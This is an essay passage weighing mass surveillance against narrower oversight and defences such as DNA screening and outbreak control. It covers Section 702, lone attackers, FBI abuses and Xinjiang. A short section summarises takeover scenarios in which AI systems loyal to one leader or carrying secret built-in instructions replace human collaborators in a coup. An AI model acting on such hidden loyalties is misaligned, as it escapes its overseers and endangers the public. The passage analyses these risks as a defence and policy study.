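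Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, and the lapse does not end such approvals before they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on evidence that the target works for a foreign power or terrorist group.

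The House of Representatives voted in April to renew the law until 2029, but in June the Senate refused to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Because the old approval is still in force, his testimony is weak evidence of how the agencies would manage without the law. In early December Congress was still considering whether to renew it through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

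### Who noticed the lone attackers

Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", posted bombs for 17 years, killing three people and injuring 23. He lived alone in a cabin in Montana without electricity or a telephone. The FBI caught him in 1996 because newspapers had printed his manifesto and his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing.

Larger studies suggest that relatives and acquaintances often know something of the plans beforehand. In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and found that about 64 per cent had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism. Kevin Strom and colleagues examined 86 American plots from 1999 to 2009 and found that police officers or members of the public had noticed the first clue in more than 80 per cent of those that failed.

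The New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, looked at 225 people charged in the United States with jihadist terrorism after 11 September 2001. Most of the investigations began with informants, community tips or other ordinary methods. The NSA's bulk phone records started at most 1.8 per cent of them, and its surveillance under Section 702 started 4.4 per cent. In more than a quarter of the cases, public records did not show how the investigation began, so the NSA's programs may have started more of them than these figures suggest.

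These figures support making it easier for worried relatives to get help rather than monitoring everybody's messages. But more than a third of the lone attackers in the first study had apparently told no relative or friend, and people who are told do not always call the police. If one silent person could release a pandemic, a method that missed a third of plotters would not be enough. Monitoring messages would miss many of the same people, because someone who confides in nobody sends few messages worth intercepting. He may still search the internet or question a chatbot, so the state would have to read those records too. To catch someone like Kaczynski, who built his bombs alone in a cabin, it would need something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, with cameras inside people's homes.

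### What secrecy hides and what AI changes

Defenders of surveillance reply that the public sees its failures but not its successes. Agencies do not want to reveal how they caught someone, and plotters who give up because they fear interception never appear in the record. That fear may also make groups slower and clumsier, as when Osama bin Laden stopped using telephones and relied on couriers.

Secrecy can't explain the oversight board's findings, though, because its members saw the classified files. They credited one programme with dozens of successes and found none for the other. Deterrence remains hard to measure. The government also says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure measures how often officials use the information, on subjects that include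 Russia and Iran, not how many attacks it prevented.

The defenders' other reply is that artificial intelligence has made older evidence out of date. It has certainly made analysis cheaper. If the 100 million people in the example each wrote 2,000 words a day, reading it all at 250 words a minute would take about 1.7 million full-time staff. An AI model that charged ten cents for every 750,000 words, roughly the price of small models in 2025, could read the same text for about $10 million a year. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and notes that the market for these tools extends well beyond authoritarian states.

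AI filters have also become more accurate at some tasks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a filter against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had cut the success rate of attempts to get round its model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while wrongly blocking an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. A version described in 2026 refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic and cost much less to run. That refusal rate is still five times the 0.01 per cent in Bostrom's example. It is also easier to recognise a dangerous question than a dangerous person, since most people who ask about poisons have no wish to use them.

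A developer's claims about how well a test detects plotters would be hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the test misses fewer than 1 per cent of plotters, the developer would have to try it on about 300 known plotters and detect all of them. The country in the example has only 100 plotters. The developer could use past terrorists or actors playing plotters instead, but the next attacker may behave differently, especially if they have a new kind of weapon.

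### A power held in reserve

Even a perfectly accurate system would face a republican objection. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their lives as he pleases, even if he never does. Pettit calls this domination. His example is a slave whose kindly master may never give an order, but who still lives at the master's mercy and has reason to keep him happy. After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed its phone programme in June 2013, the historian Quentin Skinner applied the same idea to surveillance. He argued that people lose some freedom when officials can read their messages at will, even if the officials never open one.

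This objection applies even to the mostly switched-off policing system that Bostrom considers, because citizens would still live under a government that could switch it on. Medine reported that the board had seen no sign that NSA staff misused the phone records, yet it concluded that collecting a whole nation's calls "fundamentally shifts the balance of power between the state and its citizens". The board expected journalists' sources and political groups to become more cautious. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found some evidence of such caution. Views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth or more after Snowden's disclosures, although reading them is legal.

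Pettit argues that a government does not dominate people who can control how it uses its power, for example through courts that hear both sides. He also counts private domination as a loss of freedom, and a neighbour who could release a plague at will would dominate everyone around him. On his account, a free people could accept a good deal of surveillance if they knew about it and could contest it. The phone programme did not meet these conditions. Judges first approved it in 2006 after hearing only the government's lawyers, and no court published its reasons until August 2013, after Snowden had revealed the programme.

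### What officials did with the power

In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter and recordings from bugged hotel rooms, and he believed the sender was trying to drive him to suicide. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978 partly in response to this kind of spying.

The rules have not prevented newer abuses. *FBI Section 702 query violations* describes more than 278,000 improper searches of Section 702 data between 2020 and early 2022. FBI staff looked up Black Lives Matter protesters, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, journalists and members of Congress. They also searched for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The oversight board had found no intentional abuse in 2014, so a clean record under one set of officials does not reliably predict how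 later officials will behave.

Congress tightened the rules in 2024, in a law that the House Intelligence Committee's Democrats credit with more than 50 reforms (*Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*). The FBI's count of its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to an official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. But that count may be incomplete. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* cites press reports of an unpublished court ruling that criticised agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without recording this as a search. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the real number may be much higher, and that the 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies the government can force to help.

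Agencies can also avoid these rules by buying people's location records and other personal details from commercial brokers, which American law lets them do without a warrant. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) also reports that American roads have 120,000 cameras from a single company, Flock.

China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, is a far worse case. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents about a police system in the Xinjiang region, which combines camera footage, phone data and other records to pick out suspicious people. During one week in June 2017 it flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges, together about two-thirds of those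 flagged. Officials locked people up because the system had flagged them, although the base-rate problem makes many such flags false alarms.

### When the watcher is the danger

Rulers have always needed many people to watch and coerce everyone else. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees in a country of 16 million, and even more informers. It knew a great deal about the opposition. Yet when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the security forces did not shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

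*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could weaken the restraints that worked in Leipzig. A government has to avoid antagonising its police and soldiers too much, since they can refuse orders. Protest also forces rulers to listen. Automated forces would not refuse orders, and a state that could predict protests might shut them down before they grew. Surveillance would then be much more dangerous than it was under the Stasi, because rulers could act on what they learned without needing thousands of people to cooperate.

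A few people could also use AI to take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that coups have usually needed many collaborators, and that AI systems could replace those collaborators if the systems were loyal to one leader or had secret instructions built in. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their firm's newest system and begin to use it for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the possibility that a single country, company or person could gain almost all the power in the world. Such a regime might be very hard to remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the abolition of slavery and votes for women required people to shift existing power structures, and that perfect surveillance might have prevented them from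 doing so.

These are scenarios, and nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power does not by itself establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one must explain how the power becomes harmful and why existing means of correction fail. Mass surveillance is part of that explanation because it helps rulers find the journalists, judges and protesters who might correct abuses. A conspiracy inside a government or company would also be a small group with catastrophic capability, and a surveillance system built to stop such groups would be one of the most useful things it could capture.

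A government considering such a system should therefore weigh the risk of takeover as well as the risk of attack. Suppose surveillance would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but add a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that somebody uses it to seize power permanently. If a permanent tyranny is more than five times as bad as the attack, the system does more harm than good. Nobody knows the real numbers, and in an "easy nukes" world the chance of attack without surveillance would be so large that it would outweigh almost anything else.

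Spreading the system to every country, as Bostrom's worst cases would require, raises the risk of takeover further. If each of 190 states ran its own system and had a 0.1 per cent chance of losing it to usurpers each year, the chance of at least one takeover in a given year would be about 17 per cent. People in a captured country could still hope for refuge or help abroad. A single worldwide system would leave usurpers only one target, but capturing it would create the inescapable world tyranny that Kant feared.

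## Oversight that stops short of mass surveillance

Governments can look for dangerous activity without watching most people. Police can investigate named suspects, inspectors can visit places where people do dangerous work, and citizens and employees can report what they see. Software can search sensitive data and show officials only the result. These methods reveal less about ordinary people than mass surveillance does, but each would miss some attackers.

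### Warrants and tips

American police normally need a warrant to search a home. They have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime there, and the warrant must name the place and the things they are looking for. For a wiretap, they must also show that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail, and the order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge renews it. The police learn a great deal about the suspect and something about everyone who calls him, but nothing about anybody else.

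Police need a reason for suspicion before a judge can issue a warrant, and that reason often comes from a relative. In 2018 a woman in Everett, Washington, found a detailed plan for a school shooting in a notebook on her grandson's bed and called for help. Giving Compass, a philanthropy website, describes her case in an article about a RAND study of 640 plots between 1995 and 2020 that endangered at least four people in a public place. More than half of the plots failed before anyone got hurt. How much the public contributes in general is less certain. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, few studies have measured how much people's efforts reduce the risk of terrorism, and many only record what people say they would do in imaginary situations.

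Police can also have a good lead and act on it too late. In July 1994 villagers living near Aum Shinrikyo's compound complained of fumes, and that autumn Japanese police found chemical traces of sarin in the soil. They planned to raid the cult on 22 March 1995, but its leaders expected a raid and attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March. After an earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto, police had also spent months suspecting an innocent man who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was gravely ill from the gas. More data on the rest of the population would not have corrected either mistake.

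### Visiting workplaces

Businesses accept inspections as a condition of their licence, so inspectors can visit without suspecting anyone. American officials, for example, inspect the more than 200 laboratories registered to hold the most dangerous pathogens. They check freezers, stock records and staff training, and have no reason to read scientists' private messages.

Inspections miss laboratories that nobody has registered. In December 2022 a local code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running from a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and vials labelled with the names of infectious diseases. Prosecutors later charged the man who ran it over the sale of medical test kits, not over weapons. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, argued that inspectors could monitor biological weapons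 by visiting a statistical sample of laboratories, because the work needed highly trained staff and special equipment. That was more reasonable in 1958 than it is now, when ordinary laboratories have much of that equipment.

Large data centres are easier to find because they use as much electricity as a town. Many of the ideal technical methods for checking what AI developers do are not yet feasible, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often take their place. Inspectors could count the chips and compare their power use with the work the owner has declared, but they would not notice a small group renting a single server.

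### Inspection by the people

Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, thought that inspecting only machines and materials would leave gaps that ordinary people could fill. He estimated that a country needed 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate a major power, and that each missile took about 200 person-years of work. Building that force in secret would therefore take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, from workers in nearly every skilled trade, and a single defector could expose it. He wanted disarmament treaties to require every citizen to report violations and to guarantee protection for those who did. Inspectors would constantly mail themselves test letters to find out whether a government was intercepting their mail.

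If n people know about a secret project, and each independently has a probability q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 40,000 workers, the chance of at least one report is 98 per cent even if only one worker in 10,000 is willing to come forward. With a cell of five equally loyal people, it is 0.05 per cent. Each of the five would need to be about 37 per cent likely to report for the chance to reach 90 per cent. A lone attacker has no accomplices who could report the plan. Melman's method therefore works much better against large government programmes than against small groups.

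Even in a large programme, people do not decide independently, because they share the same fears. From the 1970s the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme that broke the convention it had just signed. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Melman had warned that his method would be weak wherever a government rules by terror, and the same is true of cults. Weeks before the subway attack, Aum members abducted a man to find out where his sister was hiding after she fled the cult, and he died in captivity.

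Melman's study included opinion polls in six countries. The share of people who said they would report a secret attempt to make forbidden weapons ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan. People may not do what they tell a pollster, though Melman thought that even half that number would be a formidable obstacle. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed a related idea, detecting violations through the people who know about them instead of by searching places.

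After the Cold War the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, revived the idea of citizens reporting violations, for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. In *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993), he proposed that every country make such reporting a legal right and a duty, so that nobody could treat it as treason. In the 1958 polls, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers had been willing to report, compared with 69 per cent of other people. He therefore wanted scientists' and engineers' professional bodies to keep a register of specialists and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing.

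A register like this might draw attention to a trained expert who dropped out of sight, even if he worked alone and had no accomplices to report him. It would also monitor a whole profession without any suspicion of its members, although most of the information would be public. Rotblat expected hoaxes too, and suggested ignoring anonymous reports and punishing deliberate lies. These rules would reduce false reports but also silence insiders who are afraid to give their names.

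Recent laws on AI companies, by contrast, support anonymous reporting. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many risks from AI involved no illegal act. The California law that took effect in January 2026 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Since August 2026, whistleblower protection in the European Union has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

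Whistleblower laws could expose executives who secretly misuse their company's most powerful system, but not an outsider working alone. California's new protections mainly cover people whose job is to manage safety risks, so a colleague on another team who notices a problem has to rely on older laws.

### Finding one fact without collecting the rest

A customer who proves his age with a driving licence also reveals his name and address. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues call this the bundling problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). Whoever receives the extra information can copy it and use it for something else. Appointing an overseer does not solve this, because the overseer must also see the information and could misuse it.

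Structured transparency means deciding in advance who may learn what, when, and how they may use it, and then enforcing those limits. Trask and colleagues illustrate its five parts with a letter. The envelope hides the message from postal workers (input privacy), and the writer leaves out details that could let the reader infer more than intended (output privacy). A signature shows who wrote the letter (input verification), and an unbroken seal shows that nobody altered it (output verification). A safe that only the recipient can open controls who can change these arrangements (flow governance).

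Bomb-sniffing dogs already do something similar, since the handler learns whether a bag contains explosives and nothing else about it. But such a narrow test can make it easier to search everybody. In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed police to walk a drug-sniffing dog around a lawfully stopped car without any suspicion of drugs, partly because the dog reveals only what nobody has a right to possess. Justice David Souter objected that dogs make mistakes. A government could use the same reasoning as the Court to justify scanning every private message with software that reports only terrorist plots. Such software would make many more mistakes than the dogs because plotters are rare.

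Ben Garfinkel, one of Trask's co-authors, argues for cautious optimism about privacy. He says industrialisation gave people more privacy from relatives and neighbours, for instance through separate bedrooms and the chance to look things up alone, while governments and companies learned far more about them. He thinks institutions often collect so much data because they cannot extract only the fact they need. AI and new forms of encryption could change that if they become efficient enough, though he accepts that they were too slow for most uses when he was writing.

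In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed a series of banks in Arizona and Colorado. Agents obtained more than 150,000 phone numbers from mobile phone towers near four of the banks and searched for one that kept recurring. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later showed how several agencies could compare encrypted lists and decrypt only the numbers that recur. As long as at least one agency followed the rules, nobody would see the other customers' numbers. Neither method would find a robber who left his phone at home.

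### Checking a DNA order that nobody else can read

SecureDNA, a free screening system from a Swiss foundation, uses similar encryption to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A customer may not want outsiders to see an unpublished sequence, and the scientists who maintain the list of dangerous sequences don't want the list made public. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes how a DNA supplier can compare an order with the list while keeping both secret.

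The method is easier to follow with tiny numbers. In this example, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23.

1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and turns each into a number. Suppose that one piece becomes 3.
2. The software chooses a random secret number, say 4, and calculates 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. It sends 12 to the key servers, which cannot work back to 3 because they do not know the 4.
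3. The key servers hold a secret key, say 5. They calculate 12⁵, which leaves 18, and send that back.
4. The software cancels its own secret by raising 18 to the power 3, which undoes the power of 4 in this arithmetic. The result is 13, the same as 3⁵ would have given. The software has applied the key without ever seeing it.
5. The software sends 13 to the database, where curators have put every dangerous piece through the same key. If 13 is on the list, the order contains something dangerous.

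The real system uses numbers far too large to guess. If nothing matches, the database's operator learns little about the order except its length. The supplier still knows the sequence because it has to make the DNA, so the system protects the order's privacy only from outside screeners and eavesdroppers. To keep the key safe, the designers split it among several servers, so that any three of five could do the calculation together but two could learn nothing about the key.

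Some laboratories have permission to work with dangerous sequences. Their biosafety officer issues a digital token that lets specified sequences through. The system then notifies the officer, the head of the laboratory and the institution's legal department of each such order.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It refused about 0.4 per cent of the genes, and every refusal involved a sequence closely related to a listed danger. The developers reported these results themselves, and they expect AI-designed proteins to make screening gradually less effective. An outside review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), found that the servers could not verify who was contacting them. The developers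 have since fixed this flaw, but every digital certificate in the system still depends on one foundation.

### How states could check one another's policing

France could check whether Japan's DNA suppliers stop dangerous orders without learning the names of Japanese scientists. The two countries could agree to let a joint team place secret test orders, as many as it liked, since real plotters are too few to measure how well suppliers catch them. If a supplier caught all of 59 test orders, the team could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of such orders, because a supplier with a lower catch rate would catch all 59 with a probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 per cent.

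Covert tests can reveal failures that a review of written rules would miss. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover government testers had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The OPCW already tests laboratories in its member states by sending them samples to see whether they identify the chemicals correctly. A joint team testing DNA suppliers would also have to hide its plans from the host government, which might otherwise warn the companies.

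SecureDNA could provide another check, because its database issues a signed and dated receipt for each order, recording how many pieces it checked and against which version of the list. Inspectors could add up a supplier's receipts and compare the total with the amount of DNA it sold, without reading any sequence. A large gap would suggest that the supplier had skipped some orders. The receipts would not show whether the supplier had checked its customers.

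Police work is harder to test. Foreign reviewers could read a random sample of closed cases with the names removed and check how quickly detectives followed up each tip. Even without names, the details could identify an informant, so governments would probably withhold the most sensitive cases.

For AI, the most detailed recent proposal is a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It describes six layers of verification meant to let rival states check one another's large AI projects without seeing the models, data or code. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

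The layers that rely on people could start soonest, while developers could probably evade the technical ones until researchers solve several open problems. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not monitor ordinary users, but it would also miss small actors. It could still help against them indirectly, because a government could confirm that a rival had tested whether a powerful model could help people with weapons before releasing it widely. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) similarly applies structured transparency to AI rules, focusing on which information should reach whom, not just on whether access should be open or closed.

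Some of the monitoring equipment could also switch chips off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Emergencies, altered software and informers

Governments can lift limits on surveillance when people are frightened. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants the law required, and the public learned of it only in December 2005. France acted openly, declaring a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extending it six times and writing several of its powers into ordinary law in 2017.

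Governments can also change the technology. A screening system that looks for pathogens one year could search for something else after an update. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and rigged the machines so that the agencies could read the messages. In 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest protection to British customers.

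Networks of informers can be as oppressive as cameras. East Germany punished people who failed to report certain planned crimes, including some attempts to leave the country. In 2002 the Bush administration planned to recruit a million or more workers, such as postal staff and lorry drivers, to report suspicious activity, but Congress banned the scheme that November. A duty to report only forbidden weapons, as Melman and Rotblat proposed, would be much narrower. But even a narrow duty can discourage families from coming forward. In Britain, withholding information about terrorism can bring up to ten years in prison, so a mother who has hesitated for a month may be afraid to call.

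Republican theorists would answer these objections by dividing control. In the earlier example, requiring police to get approval from three authorities stopped almost all abusive searches but also blocked one justified search in seven. Under a threshold rule like the one SecureDNA uses for its key, any four of five authorities would have to agree. With the same error rates, this would allow 97.7 per cent of justified searches and only 0.7 per cent of abusive ones. These figures assume that the authorities judge independently. Placing some of them in other countries would make their judgments more independent, because the same attack would not frighten all of them equally.

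Published rules and public source code make secret changes harder, though outsiders must also be able to confirm that the published version is the one in use. Expiry dates have a mixed record. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 expiring powers permanent, but in 2020 it let the one the NSA had used to collect phone records in bulk lapse. An expiry date at least forces politicians to defend a power in public, often after the initial panic has passed.

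Outside inspectors are only as independent as the government allows. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without the quorum needed to start new investigations. A government cannot dismiss foreign inspectors, but it can expel them, as North Korea did in December 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later, so other states at least had a clear warning. A treaty on surveillance could provide a similar warning if each member admitted foreign inspectors to the agencies that watch its citizens.

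Stronger safeguards on the people who carry out surveillance do not help them find a lone attacker who uses common materials, confides in nobody and works at home. He gives the police no reason to seek a warrant, and he has no licensed workplace to inspect and no colleague or DNA supplier to report him. A person building a pathogen today needs equipment and genetic material, which gives inspectors and suppliers some chance of noticing him. They would have no such chance in Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, where a nuclear weapon could be made from common materials.

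## Defences that lower the need for perfect prevention

A defence limits the harm that an attack does after the police have failed to stop it. Vaccines and clean indoor air can keep a released pathogen from spreading, and repaired software can keep a hacker from getting far. Suppose that small groups attempt n attacks, that each gets past prevention with probability p, and that each one that gets past becomes catastrophic with probability d. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

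1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

If police have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 attempted attacks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent when every attack that gets through is catastrophic. It falls to about 10 per cent when only one in ten is.

The risk depends on p and d only through their product, so making defences ten times better helps as much as making the police ten times better. To get the risk down to 10 per cent without any defences, the police would have to stop 99.9 per cent of the attempts. With defences that contained nine in ten of the attacks that got through, stopping 99 per cent would be enough. Such defences lower the required share by less when there are many attackers. Against the 8,000 people in Bostrom's residual, they lower it only from 99.9987 to 99.987 per cent. For 99 per cent to be enough there, defences would have to contain all but about one in 760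 of the attacks that got through.

More attempts can also cancel the gain. If AI encouraged ten times as many people to try, 1,000 attempts against the better defences would bring the chance of catastrophe back to 63 per cent. Attackers who know the defences will also choose a weapon that gets round them, which raises d.

### Slowing an outbreak

If infections double every three days, one case becomes 128 after three weeks, so detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means dealing with one 128 times smaller. Testing sewage can provide that kind of warning. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered extra vaccine doses to children aged one to nine, and nobody in Britain was paralysed. But they were looking for polio, whereas finding an unknown pathogen requires sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which costs more and which few places do routinely.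 A terrorist could also infect 100 travellers at once instead of one person, which would skip almost seven doublings, or 20 of the 21 days gained by early detection.

An outbreak shrinks only if each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. If each would normally infect three, defences have to cut transmission by more than two-thirds. Air-cleaning ultraviolet lamps kill viruses very well in laboratories, but results from real buildings are modest. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial in four Australian care homes. Over 110 weeks, they alternated periods with lamps on and off in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms. They recorded 227 infections with the lamps on and 248 with them off, a fall of about 9 per cent that may be due to chance. The plausible range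 ran from 23 per cent fewer infections to 9 per cent more. An unplanned analysis of the trend over the whole period found 12.2 per cent fewer infections a week.

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit, and residents could still infect one another in rooms without lamps. A larger French trial, which was due to end in April 2026, may give a clearer answer. According to its protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, researchers put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and hid light-blocking filters in some, so that nobody there could tell which worked. In *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) tested far-UVC, another kind of germ-killing ultraviolet light. They ran a six-month non-randomized trial in 12 Danish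 care homes, partly to decide whether a randomized one was worth doing.

If lamps cut transmission by 9 per cent, each infected person would pass the disease to about 2.7 others instead of three, and the outbreak would keep growing. But the effects of independent measures multiply, so three that each cut transmission by a third would bring that number down to about 0.9, and the outbreak would die out.

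Masks could be one such defence. A good mask filters particles whatever pathogen they carry, so a government can buy masks before it knows which pathogen it will face. Few governments did so before Covid-19. In March 2020 the American stockpile held roughly 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion high-grade masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Masks also deteriorate in storage, so a government has to keep paying to replace them, and a stockpile that nobody has used for ten years is easy to cut from a budget.

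Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and volunteers received the first trial doses of a vaccine nine weeks later, but Britain did not authorise a fully tested one until December. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to shorten this to 100 days. If cases doubled every three days, a single case would on paper lead to more cases than there are people in the world within those 100 days. If other measures slowed the doubling to once every two weeks, there would be only about 140 cases. A fast vaccine can therefore end a pandemic that masks, clean air and isolation have already slowed, but it can't replace them. Not all governments are moving towards faster vaccines. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type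 that reached trials first in 2020.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

AI has already changed computer security much more than it has changed public health. Partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic got this figure by surveying some of the partners, and thinks the true total is at least five times higher.

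Repairs lag far behind discovery. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who tracks the flaws Anthropic reports publicly, counted 202 fixed out of 26,153 findings (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had confirmed 5,276 of its 37,966 findings as real and distinct, and software maintainers had fixed 217 (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). At the average pace since April, about 31 a month, repairing the rest of the confirmed flaws would take more than 13 years.

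That overstates the problem somewhat, because the public list appears to leave out what Glasswing partners found and fixed in their own products. But it shows that work piles up when people have to check the findings. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have to check each report too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for its models to help such projects, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic offre Claude Mythos 5 con Claude Security*, although the maintainers are mostly short of time.

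A software fix protects people only once it is installed. In March 2017 Microsoft issued an update for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes resisting a shock like this from absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. For example, a hospital that has practised working on paper can absorb an attack that disables its computers.

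### Preparing before a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. In the formula, the capability stays in circulation and society lowers d. Several writers propose adaptation as the main response to dangerous technology, but they disagree about how much restriction should accompany it.

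Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants inventors to speed up technologies that protect people, as in Bostrom's differential technological development, but he limits this to technologies that do not give more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025) he cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of what to avoid, because he thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves. He argues that free societies do best where defence is easy, and that where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that is a non-issue because filters already clean most indoor air, pocket testers detect the virus, and 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if infected.

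Buterin thinks the best objection to d/acc is that dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, long before these defences are built. He would first rely on liability. Courts could make people pay for the harm their AI does, and could also hold the owners of hacked equipment responsible, which would give every laboratory and power company a reason to secure its computers. If that were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer computers, would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Each approval would cover all of these chips, so the restraint on states would be mutual and nobody could use the system to switch off a single country.

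Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is more doubtful about restriction. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She expects such a plan to become steadily more invasive and less effective, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI skill keeps falling. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Governments could at first guard a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

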